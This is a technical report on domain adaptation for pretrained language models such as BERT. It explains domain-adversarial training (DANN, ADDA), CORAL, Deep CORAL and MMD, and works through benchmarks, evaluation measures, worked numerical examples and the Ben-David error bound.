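# Domain-adversarial and CORAL-style domain adaptation for pretrained language models

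## The problem: a classifier trained on one kind of text and used on another

Domain adaptation deals with machine learning models that learn from one kind of data and are then used on another. In language processing, the model is usually a text classifier, which assigns each text to one of a few classes, such as positive or negative. These classifiers learn from examples labelled by hand, and they make more mistakes on texts that differ from those examples. Labelling new examples for every kind of text is slow and expensive, so since the mid-2000s researchers have looked for ways to adapt classifiers using unlabelled text, which is usually plentiful. One family of methods, which includes domain-adversarial training and CORAL, changes the model so that its internal representations of the two kinds of text are similar.

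Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on book reviews and then used to classify reviews of kitchen appliances as positive or negative. Book reviews are the source domain, where labels exist, and kitchen reviews are the target domain, where labels are missing. A domain here is a body of text with its own distribution, in which some words, lengths and styles are common and others rare. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, formally define a domain as a feature space together with a probability distribution P(X) over it. They also warn that people in the field use the word loosely, for whatever mix of topic, style and genre separates one dataset from another.

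Reviewers call a good novel gripping or moving and a good saucepan sturdy or easy to clean. The book classifier was trained only on labeled book reviews, so it may not recognize the words used to praise a saucepan.

A classifier guesses better if it starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict words in a large body of general text. Much of the evidence on domain adaptation comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018. The base version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and learned largely by filling in hidden words in some 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. To classify a review, BERT splits it into word pieces, puts a special marker in front, and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each piece and for the marker. The marker's vector, called the CLS vector (for "classification"), serves as a summary of the whole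 text and is the feature vector that the classifier itself takes as input. This classifier is often a single layer that turns the 768 numbers into one score per class.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train this network on labelled examples of the task. Write φ for the part that turns a text x into its feature vector and w for the layer on top. Plain fine-tuning adjusts both so as to minimise the average loss over n labelled source texts,

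(1/n) Σ ℓ( w(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ ),

where yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives that label less probability. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use the statistical name for this recipe, empirical risk minimisation or ERM. Papers on text more often write "source-only". Nothing in the formula refers to the target domain. Alignment methods add a second term that does, a penalty on differences between source and target feature vectors.

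Fine-tuning without adaptation already works fairly well. In *UDALM*, Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) fine-tuned BERT on book reviews alone and measured 91.75% accuracy on kitchen reviews. For the same pair of domains, *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) reports 76.40% for logistic regression and 84.45% for a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates BERT. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in their details, but pretraining seems to have removed about half of the BiLSTM's errors without any domain alignment. An adaptation method for BERT can therefore improve accuracy on this pair by at most about eight points.

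### Which data each setting may use

Papers on the subject work under different rules about training data, and the names of the settings stand for those rules.

| Setting | Labelled training text | Unlabelled training text | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | books | none | kitchen |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | books | kitchen | kitchen |
| Multi-source adaptation | books, DVDs, electronics | kitchen | kitchen |
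| Domain generalisation | books, DVDs, electronics | none | kitchen |

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the source data has labels and the target data does not. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) uses "semi-supervised" only when a few target labels are also available. A researcher who trains without target labels but uses 200 of them to decide when to stop training is no longer working in the unsupervised setting, a point Karouzos and colleagues make about earlier work.

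Domain generalisation is the hardest of these settings because the target is unknown until test time. The model can only rely on patterns that stay the same across its training domains, and these may not hold in the next one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this setting the best approximation to real prediction problems. Ramponi and Plank use the term for a single system that must do well on several targets known in advance, so its meaning needs checking in each paper.

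Method names can mislead in the same way. Domain-adversarial training normally compares labelled source text with unlabelled target text. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) used it without target text, training on three source domains and holding out the fourth. A poor score in that setting is weak evidence of how the method performs with unlabelled target text.

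### Three ways in which domains differ

A labelled text is a pair (x, y), and the probability of the pair splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) derive three simple kinds of shift from these two products by changing one factor and keeping the other fixed.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) differs between domains while p(y | x) stays the same, so any given text would get the same label in both. The move from book reviews to kitchen-product reviews is largely of this kind, since the reviews mention different things but a reader who knew both fields would judge them by the same standard. In principle, weighting each source text by p_T(x)/p_S(x), its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain, corrects the shift exactly. Reweighting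 breaks down when the domains barely overlap. Blender reviews hardly ever appear among book reviews, so no weighting of the book reviews can supply them. Matching the domains in feature space is appealing because two texts with no words in common can still lie close together there.

Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, is a change in the class proportions p(y) while the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. *Adapt in Contexts* (2023) describes a three-class version of the Amazon review data in which one set of 6,000 book reviews has 2,000 negative, 2,000 neutral and 2,000 positive, while a second set of 6,000 has 513 negative, 663 neutral and 4,824 positive (about 80%). Label shift can also be corrected by weighting each source example by its class's target proportion divided by its source proportion. For a move from the first set to the second, the weights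 are 0.26 for negative reviews, 0.33 for neutral and 2.41 for positive. This requires knowing or estimating the target proportions, since unlabelled text has no class labels to count.

The usual experiment on these data makes the problem worse. The labelled source set and the test set are balanced between positive and negative examples, but the unlabelled target set is four-fifths positive. A method that matches source and target features therefore tries to align two sets with different label proportions.

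Under concept shift, p(y | x) differs between the two domains, so the same text deserves a different label in each. For example, Ruder and Plank (2018), in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, count three-star reviews as negative, while the three-class data have a separate neutral class. A lukewarm review of a toaster is therefore negative under one scheme and neutral under the other. Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data, because learning how labels depend on texts requires seeing the two together.

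Real domains mix all three. Ramponi and Plank say they focus on covariate shift because they assume no target labels, and most of the field has done the same. Assuming covariate shift is reasonable for product reviews, but less so for a move from product reviews to financial news, where "positive" may mean good for the share price instead of pleased with the purchase.

### The Amazon reviews benchmark

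*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced the dataset used for most of the older results. It contains Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, rated from one to five stars. The standard version labels reviews with one or two stars negative and those with four or five positive, and leaves out three-star reviews. Each domain has 2,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive, and a larger pool of unlabelled ones. Karouzos and colleagues used 20,000 unlabelled reviews each for books, DVDs and electronics, and 17,805 for kitchen appliances. The four domains give twelve ordered source-target pairs, and papers usually report the average over all twelve.

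Some pairs are harder than others. In the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, plain fine-tuned BERT scored 93.30% when trained on electronics reviews and tested on kitchen appliance reviews, but 87.23% when trained on kitchen appliances and tested on DVDs. Its two highest scores were between electronics and kitchen appliances, one in each direction. Its four lowest, from 87.23% to 88.15%, came from training on one of those two domains and testing on books or DVDs, perhaps because reviewers of books and films write a lot about plots and people.

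Two papers that cite this benchmark may have run different tests. Ruder and Plank represented each review by 5,000 weighted counts of single words and word pairs, trained on 2,000 labelled source and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, and used 200 labelled target reviews for validation. *Adversarial Training Based Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Sentiment Analysis* (2020) criticises the common pre-processed version because it discards word order, which makes it useless for models that take sentences as input. Scores from word-count models and scores from BERT are therefore not directly comparable, even when they are reported under the same dataset name.

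The test sets are also small, which limits what they can show. An accuracy of 90% measured on 2,000 reviews has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-point difference is only twenty reviews. Averaging over twelve pairs helps somewhat less than it seems to, because each of the four test sets is used three times. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, also worry that large models' pretraining data included public test sets, so a high score may reflect memorization. They were discussing two other sentiment datasets, but these reviews have been public since 2007 and are at least as exposed.

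### What counts as a gain

Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, is the usual measure on balanced data. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of texts in the class that were assigned to it). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

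The choice of measure matters when the classes are uneven. A program that labelled every review positive would score 80% accuracy on the lopsided set of book reviews, but a macro F1 of only 0.30. AUROC does not depend on where the model draws the line between the classes. A model with high AUROC and low accuracy on the target still ranks the texts well and has only misplaced its threshold, which is a much smaller fault than failing to recognise sentiment. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports accuracy, macro F1 and AUROC for a transfer test on 20,000 Amazon reviews.

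A gain is the target accuracy (or F1) of a method minus that of plain fine-tuning, with the same pretrained model and labelled source data. The method of Karouzos and colleagues keeps training BERT to fill in hidden words of target text while it learns the task from source labels. It reached 93.21% from books to kitchen, a gain of 1.46 points. Over all twelve source-target pairs it averaged 91.74%, against 89.93% for plain fine-tuning, a gain of 1.81. The abstract instead reports an improvement of 1.11 points because it compares the method with the best earlier one, which used a different pretrained model. Such comparisons can hide a method's weakness as well as its strength. R-PERL, an adaptation method from 2020, averages 87.50% in the same table, which is lower than BERT with no adaptation.

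The natural ceiling is the score of the same model after training on labelled target text. It is a practical ceiling and not a mathematical one, since more labels or a better model would raise it, but it shows how much there is to win. Harkare and colleagues supply the numbers for BERT trained on IMDb film reviews, where it scores an F1 of 0.913 on further film reviews:

| Target | F1 after training on film reviews | F1 after training on the target | Drop from 0.913 | Room below the ceiling |
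|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Hotels | 0.841 | 0.963 | 0.072 | 0.122 |
| Tweets | 0.690 | 0.826 | 0.223 | 0.136 |

Harkare and colleagues judge methods by the drop in performance from source to target, which they call the generalisation gap. The table shows why this drop is a poor substitute for the gain on the target. A model trained on labelled hotel reviews classifies them easily, so the drop understates what adaptation could recover. Tweets are hard to classify even with labels, so the drop greatly overstates it. A method can also shrink the drop by getting worse on the source.

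A third measure, from the benchmark's first paper, is the share of the gap below the ceiling that a method closes. Blitzer and colleagues reported that their method cut the error due to adaptation by 46% on average relative to a supervised baseline. The gain in points depends on the size of the gap. Closing 46% of the gap in the table would add 0.062 to the F1 on tweets and 0.012 on Amazon products.

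In the transductive setting, a method is tested on the same target texts that it used, without labels, in training. Because the model has been fitted to those particular texts, its score on new ones from the same domain may be lower. Tran and colleagues state that their experiments are transductive, with 872 sentences from film reviews and only 93 from financial news as targets. Karouzos and colleagues kept their labelled target reviews out of training. (Ramponi and Plank use "transductive" more broadly, for any transfer in which the task stays the same and the domain changes.) The transductive score is the relevant one for sorting a fixed archive, while classifying future reviews calls for a score on texts kept out of training.

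## How the alignment methods work

For most alignment methods, the training loss is

total loss = task loss on labelled source texts + λ × distance between source and target features.

The weight λ sets how much the alignment penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives plain fine-tuning. The penalty is meant to make source and target features look alike, so that a classifier trained on source features should also work on target features. The methods differ in how they measure the distance between the two sets of features. DANN trains a second classifier to tell the domains apart and uses its errors, CORAL compares covariances, and MMD compares averages.

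### DANN and gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe it under its present name, domain-adversarial neural network or DANN, and also apply it to the Amazon reviews. The network has three parts:

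- The feature extractor φ turns a text into a feature vector. In BERT, this part consists of the twelve layers that produce the CLS vector.
- The task classifier w turns that vector into class probabilities, as in plain fine-tuning.
- The domain classifier D takes the same vector and outputs the probability that the text comes from the target domain.

After training, the domain classifier has no further use, and only φ and w remain.

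Each training step uses a batch of texts, half from the source and half from the target. Ganin and colleagues used 64 of each. The feature extractor computes a vector for every text. The task classifier processes only the source vectors, and its loss, L_task, is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The domain classifier processes all the vectors, and its loss, L_dom, is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct domain. If it gives the correct domain a probability of 90%, its loss on that text is 0.105. If it always gives each domain 50%, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, which is the lowest average loss it can reach when the features carry no information about the domain.

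Each part then takes a small step, whose size depends on the learning rate μ:

w ← w − μ ∂L_task/∂w

D ← D − μ ∂L_dom/∂D

φ ← φ − μ ( ∂L_task/∂φ − λ ∂L_dom/∂φ )

Each classifier reduces its own loss. The feature extractor reduces the task loss and, because of the minus sign inside the bracket, increases the domain loss. Over many steps, it should lose the information that separates the domains and keep what the task classifier needs. The solution is a saddle point, where neither the domain classifier nor the rest of the network can improve its objective by changing alone.

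Deep learning libraries minimise a single loss by backpropagation, which doesn't directly produce the update for φ because that update subtracts the gradient of L_dom. Ganin and Lempitsky solve this by placing a gradient reversal layer, which has no learned parameters, between φ and D. The layer copies the feature vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Minimising the ordinary sum L_task + L_dom then produces the three updates above.

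When training uses a gradient reversal layer, the domain loss must be added to the task loss. Ganin and colleagues print one combined objective with both a reversal layer and a minus sign in front of the domain loss. Code copied from that objective would train the domain classifier to give wrong answers and the feature extractor to make the domains easier to classify. The separate update rules in the same paper are correct.

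To see the size of the effect, take one parameter of the feature extractor. Suppose the task loss has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to it, the domain loss has a gradient of 0.2, and λ is 0.1. The reversal layer turns 0.2 into −0.02, so the combined gradient is

0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.0048, compared with 0.0050 under plain fine-tuning. Lowering this parameter helps both classifiers, so the reversal makes the step 4% smaller to keep the domains slightly harder to tell apart. Without the reversal, the combined gradient would be 0.52 and the step would help the domain classifier. With the reversal and λ = 1, the combined gradient would be 0.3, and any λ above 2.5 would reverse the step and raise the task loss.

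The balance can shift during training even if λ stays fixed. Once the model fits its source texts well, the task gradient may shrink to 0.01. With the same domain gradient, the combined gradient is then 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the alignment term determines the direction of the step.

At the start of training, the domain classifier has random weights and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ gradually from 0 to 1 with the formula

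λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the warm-up is over fairly early. They did not tune the constant 10. Ganin and colleagues apply the schedule only to the feature extractor and keep a weight of 1 for the domain classifier, which then learns at full speed from the first step. Tran and colleagues use a simpler warm-up, a straight line over the first 500 steps that ends at λ = 0.1.

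The reversed gradient vanishes when the domain classifier separates the domains too easily, as Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. If the classifier gives a target text a 99% probability of being a target text, the derivative of its loss with respect to its raw output score is only 0.01 in size, so the feature extractor receives almost no gradient when the domains are furthest apart. A common remedy is to train the feature extractor on the domain loss with the domain labels swapped, which raises the derivative to 0.99. At 50%, the two methods give the same gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried swapped labels and saw no significant improvement, so the remedy may matter less in practice than this arithmetic suggests.

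Tzeng and colleagues use swapped labels in ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation), which has a separate feature extractor, or encoder, for each domain. ADDA first fine-tunes a source encoder and a task classifier without alignment. It then freezes the source encoder and trains a copy of it, the target encoder, until a domain classifier can no longer distinguish the copy's target vectors from the frozen source vectors. At test time, a target text passes through the target encoder and then the original task classifier. Because the source encoder is frozen, alignment cannot lower source accuracy. However, no labelled text constrains the target encoder during the adversarial stage. Only its starting point ties its features to the classes, and Tzeng and colleagues warn that it may quickly reach a degenerate solution without careful initialisation. They tested ADDA on images. With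 BERT, training would require two copies of the model.

### CORAL in closed form

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches the covariance of the source features to that of the target features without an adversary or any change to the network. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) do this in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* by applying one matrix to the source feature vectors. The covariance matrix of d features is a d × d table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal, and the other entries measure how two features vary together. For BERT's 768 features, the table has 589,824 entries, of which 295,296 are distinct because it is symmetric.

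The method works on feature vectors that the network has already computed, after a normalisation that gives every feature a mean of zero. Write X_S for the matrix of source vectors, with one text per row, and C_S and C_T for the two covariance matrices. The new source vectors are

X_S* = X_S C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2).

Multiplying by C_S^(−1/2) whitens the source features, which means that each now has a variance of one and no two are correlated. Multiplying by C_T^(1/2) re-colours them with the variances and correlations of the target. The result has the right covariance because

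C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2) C_S C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2) = C_T.

A classifier then learns from the new source vectors and their labels. The original experiments used a linear support vector machine. The target vectors do not change.

For example, two features might have a mean of zero in both domains, with source covariance diag(4, 1) and target covariance diag(1, 1). Then C_S^(−1/2) is diag(1/2, 1) and C_T^(1/2) is the identity, so CORAL halves the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. A source text at (3, 1) moves to (1.5, 1). Without this step, the classifier would learn its weight for the first feature from values spread twice as widely as those in the target.

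The published code gives a slightly different answer because it first adds 1 to every diagonal entry of both matrices. This guarantees that C_S is invertible, which it otherwise isn't when there are no more texts than features. In the example, the matrices become diag(5, 2) and diag(2, 2), and the first feature is multiplied by √(2/5), or about 0.63. Its variance falls from 4 to 1.6 instead of 1. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changed when they varied the added constant between 0 and 1, although they tested this on images.

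Rescaling each feature separately would also have solved the two-feature example, but CORAL transfers the correlations between features as well. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) gives the example of a target domain of Western films, in which most people wear hats, so a feature that responds to heads is correlated with one that responds to hats. CORAL gives the source vectors the same correlation before the classifier learns from them.

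CORAL's inventors argue that whitening both domains, which would give each the identity as its covariance, fails because the source and target vectors probably occupy different subspaces. They also found it better to move the source towards the target than the reverse, possibly because the classifier then learns from source labels and target structure together. The transformation took less than a minute on a laptop for 795 source and 2,817 target vectors of 4,096 numbers each. With a linear classifier, one can transform its weights instead of the features, which saves computation when there are few classifiers and very many target texts.

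### Deep CORAL

Closed-form CORAL cannot change how the network computes its features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turn the same idea into a penalty for use during fine-tuning:

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F / (4d²).

The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. In the two-feature example, C_S − C_T is diag(3, 0), so the squared norm is 9. Dividing by 4d² = 16 gives a loss of 9/16 = 0.5625. The loss would be zero if the covariances were equal.

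The gradient on a text's features is proportional to their distance from the batch mean, so unusual texts get the largest gradients. In the example, the first feature moves towards the mean for source texts and away from it for target texts. Both domains pass through one shared network, and their variances converge to a value between 4 and 1, whereas the closed form changes the source variance to match the target's.

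The network can reduce the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every text to the same point, which makes both covariances zero but leaves the features useless. Sun and Saenko note this risk and rely on the task loss to prevent it, since no classifier can separate the classes when all texts have the same features. Partly shrinking the features also lowers the loss. Halving every feature in both domains divides the covariances by 4 and the loss by 16, from 0.5625 to 0.035 in the example, although the first feature is still spread twice as widely in the source as in the target. A falling CORAL loss is therefore weak evidence that the domains have become more alike.

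Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the task loss and the CORAL loss were about equal at the end of training. They computed the covariances from each batch of 128 images and applied the loss to the network's last layer, which had 31 outputs, so each covariance matrix had 496 distinct entries.

The covariance matrix of BERT's CLS vector is hard to estimate from a small batch. If two domains had identical distributions of 768 independent, normally distributed features with a variance of one, batches of 32 source and 32 target texts would still give an average CORAL loss of about 0.016 from sampling noise. A real difference of 0.1 in every entry of the covariance matrix would add only 0.0025. The noise partly averages out across batches, but shrinking the features reduces it along with any real difference, so it adds to the pull towards collapse.

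Some later implementations also match the means. The CORAL algorithm in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), a study of datasets with realistic shifts between domains, uses both feature means and covariances. The code in *algorithms/deepCORAL.py source* adds the average squared difference between the means to the average squared difference between the covariances. It averages over d² entries and does not divide by 4, so it returns 2.25 for the two-feature example. A value of λ taken from one paper can therefore be four times too strong or too weak in another's code. The Deep CORAL loss that Sun and Saenko published contains only the covariances, although Tzeng and colleagues describe the method as matching both the mean and the covariance.

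### MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy compares averages, after a function ψ has mapped each feature vector into a larger space:

MMD² = ‖ (1/n) Σ ψ(sᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(tⱼ) ‖²,

where s₁ to sₙ are source vectors and t₁ to tₘ are target vectors. In the simplest case ψ leaves the vectors unchanged, and MMD is the distance between the two means. If the source mean is (2, 0) and the target mean is (0, 0), then MMD² is 4. Ganin and Lempitsky regard penalties of this kind as a first-order approximation to their own method.

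In the two-feature example above, both means are zero, so this simple version gives exactly zero and misses the difference in spread. A richer ψ can detect it. The enlarged space may even have infinitely many dimensions, because the computation never needs ψ itself. It needs only a kernel k(a, b), the inner product of ψ(a) and ψ(b), which acts as a similarity score for two vectors. Expanding the square gives

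MMD² = average of k over source pairs + average of k over target pairs − 2 × average of k over mixed pairs.

The value is large when texts resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble texts from the other domain.

The kernel k(a, b) = (1 + a·b)² connects MMD to CORAL, as Sun, Feng and Saenko noted. With this kernel, MMD² is twice the squared distance between the means plus the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices of second moments (average products of pairs of features). When the means are zero, the second moments are the covariances, so MMD² equals the numerator of the Deep CORAL loss, which is 9 in the two-feature example.

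The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²). With enough data, MMD under this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it detects any difference between them. In practice, this depends on the width σ. With σ = 1, two vectors have a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of 1, but only about 0.000004 at a distance of 5. If all the texts in a batch are that far apart, every similarity is close to zero except that of each text with itself. The formula then returns about 1/n + 1/m regardless of the domains, which is 0.125 for 16 texts from each, and the network receives almost no gradient.

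Tran and colleagues set σ to 1 for vectors of 1,024 numbers. This setting is worth checking against the typical distance between texts. Multi-kernel MMD reduces the dependence on σ by combining several kernels. Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) use multi-kernel MMD on BERT in *UDApter*. They found that CORAL and central moment discrepancy, which compares further moments of the two distributions, performed about as well.

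### What each method can detect

The two-feature example also shows a limit of DANN. The simplest version by Ganin and colleagues uses logistic regression as its domain classifier, which draws one straight boundary through the feature space. When the source and target means are the same, the best such classifier gives every text a 50% probability of being a source text, however different the spreads are. The feature extractor then receives a gradient of zero, so this version of DANN matches only the means. A domain classifier with a hidden layer can learn that texts far from zero on the first feature are probably source texts. This rule is about 66% accurate if the features are normally distributed, and it gives the feature extractor a signal to reduce the difference in spread.

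| Method | What it matches | Extra network | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | whatever the domain classifier can tell apart | domain classifier | differences too complex for that classifier |
| ADDA | the same, by moving only target features | domain classifier and a second encoder | the same, and loss of class information in the target encoder |
| CORAL, closed form | covariances, by one linear map | none | means, and anything beyond covariances |
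| Deep CORAL | covariances, batch by batch | none | the same, and a shrinking of all features |
| MMD between means | means | none | variances, correlations and shape |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | the whole distribution | none | differences at distances far from σ |

None of the penalties uses the classes of the target texts. If positive reviews sat at +1 and negative reviews at −1 in the source, and these positions were swapped in the target, the domains would count as perfectly aligned under every method in the table, but the classifier would get every target review wrong.

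### Where the penalty attaches in a transformer

The natural place to attach the alignment penalty in BERT is the CLS vector, because the task classifier takes it as input. The penalty's gradient then flows back through all twelve layers. The penalty can also be attached after the task layer, as Sun and Saenko did. In a two-class sentiment classifier, that layer has only two outputs, so their covariance matrix has three distinct entries. Matching these is easy but constrains the rest of the network very little. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest choosing the layer by measuring how far apart the source and target means are at each one.

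Karouzos and colleagues ran adversarial training on all of BERT, starting from a copy that had already continued its language-modelling training on target reviews. Any difference between that run and plain fine-tuning therefore combines the effects of the adversarial training and the extra language-modelling training.

Malik and colleagues freeze BERT and train adapters, which are small modules inside each layer. An adapter compresses a vector of 768 numbers to a much shorter one, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the layer's normal output. On the Amazon reviews they use a reduction factor of 32, which leaves 24 numbers in the middle. Each adapter then has about 38,000 parameters, so all twelve together equal about 0.4% of BERT's parameter count. The penalty is the sum of the MMD values at all twelve layers, which aligns the domains gradually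 through the network instead of only at the end.

Malik and colleagues train the adapters in two ways. The joint version has one adapter per layer, trained on the task loss and the alignment penalty together. The two-step version first trains a domain adapter on the penalty alone, without any labels, then freezes it and trains a task adapter on top of it with source labels. This allows a task adapter to be reused with another pair of domains. For comparison, they also put DANN into adapters, with a task classifier and a domain classifier on each of the last three layers. They added the classifiers one layer at a time and found that three layers worked best.

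Tran and colleagues keep the pretrained model frozen. They compute and store one embedding per text, then train a two-layer network on the stored embeddings, applying DANN, MMD or both to its 1,024 outputs. The alignment can reweight and combine what the embeddings contain but cannot recover information that the frozen model left out. It also cannot damage the pretrained model, although the small network may still discard useful features.

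### Cost and settings

The penalties take little compute. A domain classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the size Ganin and Lempitsky used for most of their experiments, has about 1.8 million parameters when its input is a 768-number vector, less than 2% of BERT's total. CORAL and MMD need only a few matrix operations per batch. Most of the extra compute goes to running the target texts through the model. With equal numbers of source and target texts, a training step takes about twice as long as in plain fine-tuning. Storing the embeddings avoids this, since each text then passes through the large model only once.

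Searching for good settings can take much more compute than a single run. DANN needs a value of λ, a warm-up schedule, a size and learning rate for the domain classifier, and a stopping rule. Deep CORAL needs λ, a layer and a batch large enough to estimate covariances. MMD needs λ and one or more kernel widths. Closed-form CORAL needs only the constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrices. Ganin and colleagues, in their experiments on reviews, searched nine values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and two hidden-layer sizes, which gave 18 combinations for each of the twelve domain pairs.

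Published values of λ for DANN on pretrained language models differ by a factor of ten. Karouzos and colleagues tried 1, 0.1, 0.01 and a gradual schedule, and reported results for 0.01, which worked best. Malik and colleagues used 0.04, and Tran and colleagues used 0.1. These values are not strictly comparable, because the effect of λ depends on the domain classifier and on the scale of the features. In the numerical example, a λ of 0.01 gives a combined gradient of 0.498, almost the same as plain fine-tuning.

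Methods differ on whether the alignment weight should rise or fall during training. Ganin and Lempitsky raise it from zero because they consider the early signal from an untrained domain classifier unreliable. Malik and colleagues reverse this schedule for their joint adapters. They multiply the task loss by Ganin and Lempitsky's λ and the MMD penalty by 1 − λ, so the task loss starts with zero weight, while alignment starts at full weight and fades almost to nothing. They found that reducing the divergence beyond a certain point made training unstable and brought no further gain. MMD has no classifier to train, so its signal is usable from the first step, and each schedule may be reasonable for its own penalty.

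## What theory promises and what it rules out

DANN grew out of a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The theorem puts an upper limit on a classifier's error in a target domain, using quantities that mostly require no target labels. Alignment methods try to shrink one of these quantities. The theorem is correct, but it supports alignment less than it first seems to, and later work proved that alignment itself causes errors when the class proportions differ between domains.

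### The bound

Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the shares of source and target texts that a classifier h gets wrong. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Then for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + J.

The source error ε_S(h) comes from labelled source texts. The divergence d(S, T) compares the domains through pairs of classifiers. Two classifiers might disagree on 5% of source texts and 20% of target texts, a difference of 15 points. Half the divergence is the largest such difference that any pair in H can produce:

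½ d(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |.

This distance between book reviews and kitchen reviews counts only the differences that make classifiers in H disagree. We can estimate it from a finite sample of unlabelled texts, which would be impossible to do reliably for a distance that counted every difference.

J is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. The literature usually calls it λ, but this report uses λ for the alignment weight. Ben-David and colleagues expected J to be small for product reviews, because a classifier that gave positive weight to all words of praise and negative weight to all words of complaint would work for any product. Measuring J requires target labels.

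The proof takes three steps, which are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose h gets 5% of book reviews wrong. The best joint classifier, h*, gets 4% of book reviews and 6% of kitchen reviews wrong, so J is 10%. Suppose also that half the divergence is 10 points.

1. Where h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5 + 4 = 9% of book reviews.
2. Moving to kitchen reviews can raise their disagreement by at most 10 points, to 19%.
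3. On a kitchen review, h can be wrong only if h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most 6 + 19 = 25%.

The formula gives the same total, 5 + 10 + 10.

The version for finite samples adds a term for the uncertainty in the estimated divergence,

4 √( (2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on BERT's 768 features, v is 769. With 20,000 texts from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 3.6, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 45 million texts from each domain. The bound is therefore a guide to what matters and not a usable guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues treated it that way. In their sentiment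 experiments, with apparel reviews as the target, the estimated distance from books or DVDs was already well above one half, but more distant sources did give higher target error, as the bound suggests.

### The proxy A-distance

Computing the divergence exactly is intractable even for linear classifiers. A 2006 paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, introduced a substitute, the proxy A-distance. The procedure is to mix source and target texts, train a new classifier to tell them apart, and measure its error ε_D on texts kept out of training. The distance is

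d_A = 2(1 − 2ε_D).

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. A perfect one gives 2.

The 2006 experiments transferred a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from financial news to biomedical abstracts. With about 3 million yes-or-no features per word, the two domains were easy to separate. An error of 5.1% in telling them apart gives the paper's distance of 2(1 − 2 × 0.051) = 1.796. Randomly projecting these features onto 200 numbers reduced the distance to 0.223, which corresponds to an error of about 44%.

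The random projection made the domains look alike but raised the tagger's error on biomedical text from 25.3% to 56.1%. Another set of 200 features, which linked words of the two domains through their co-occurrence with words common to both, had almost the same distance between domains, 0.211, but an error of 21.6%. In this case the problem was detectable from the source data, because the random features had a much higher training loss on financial news.

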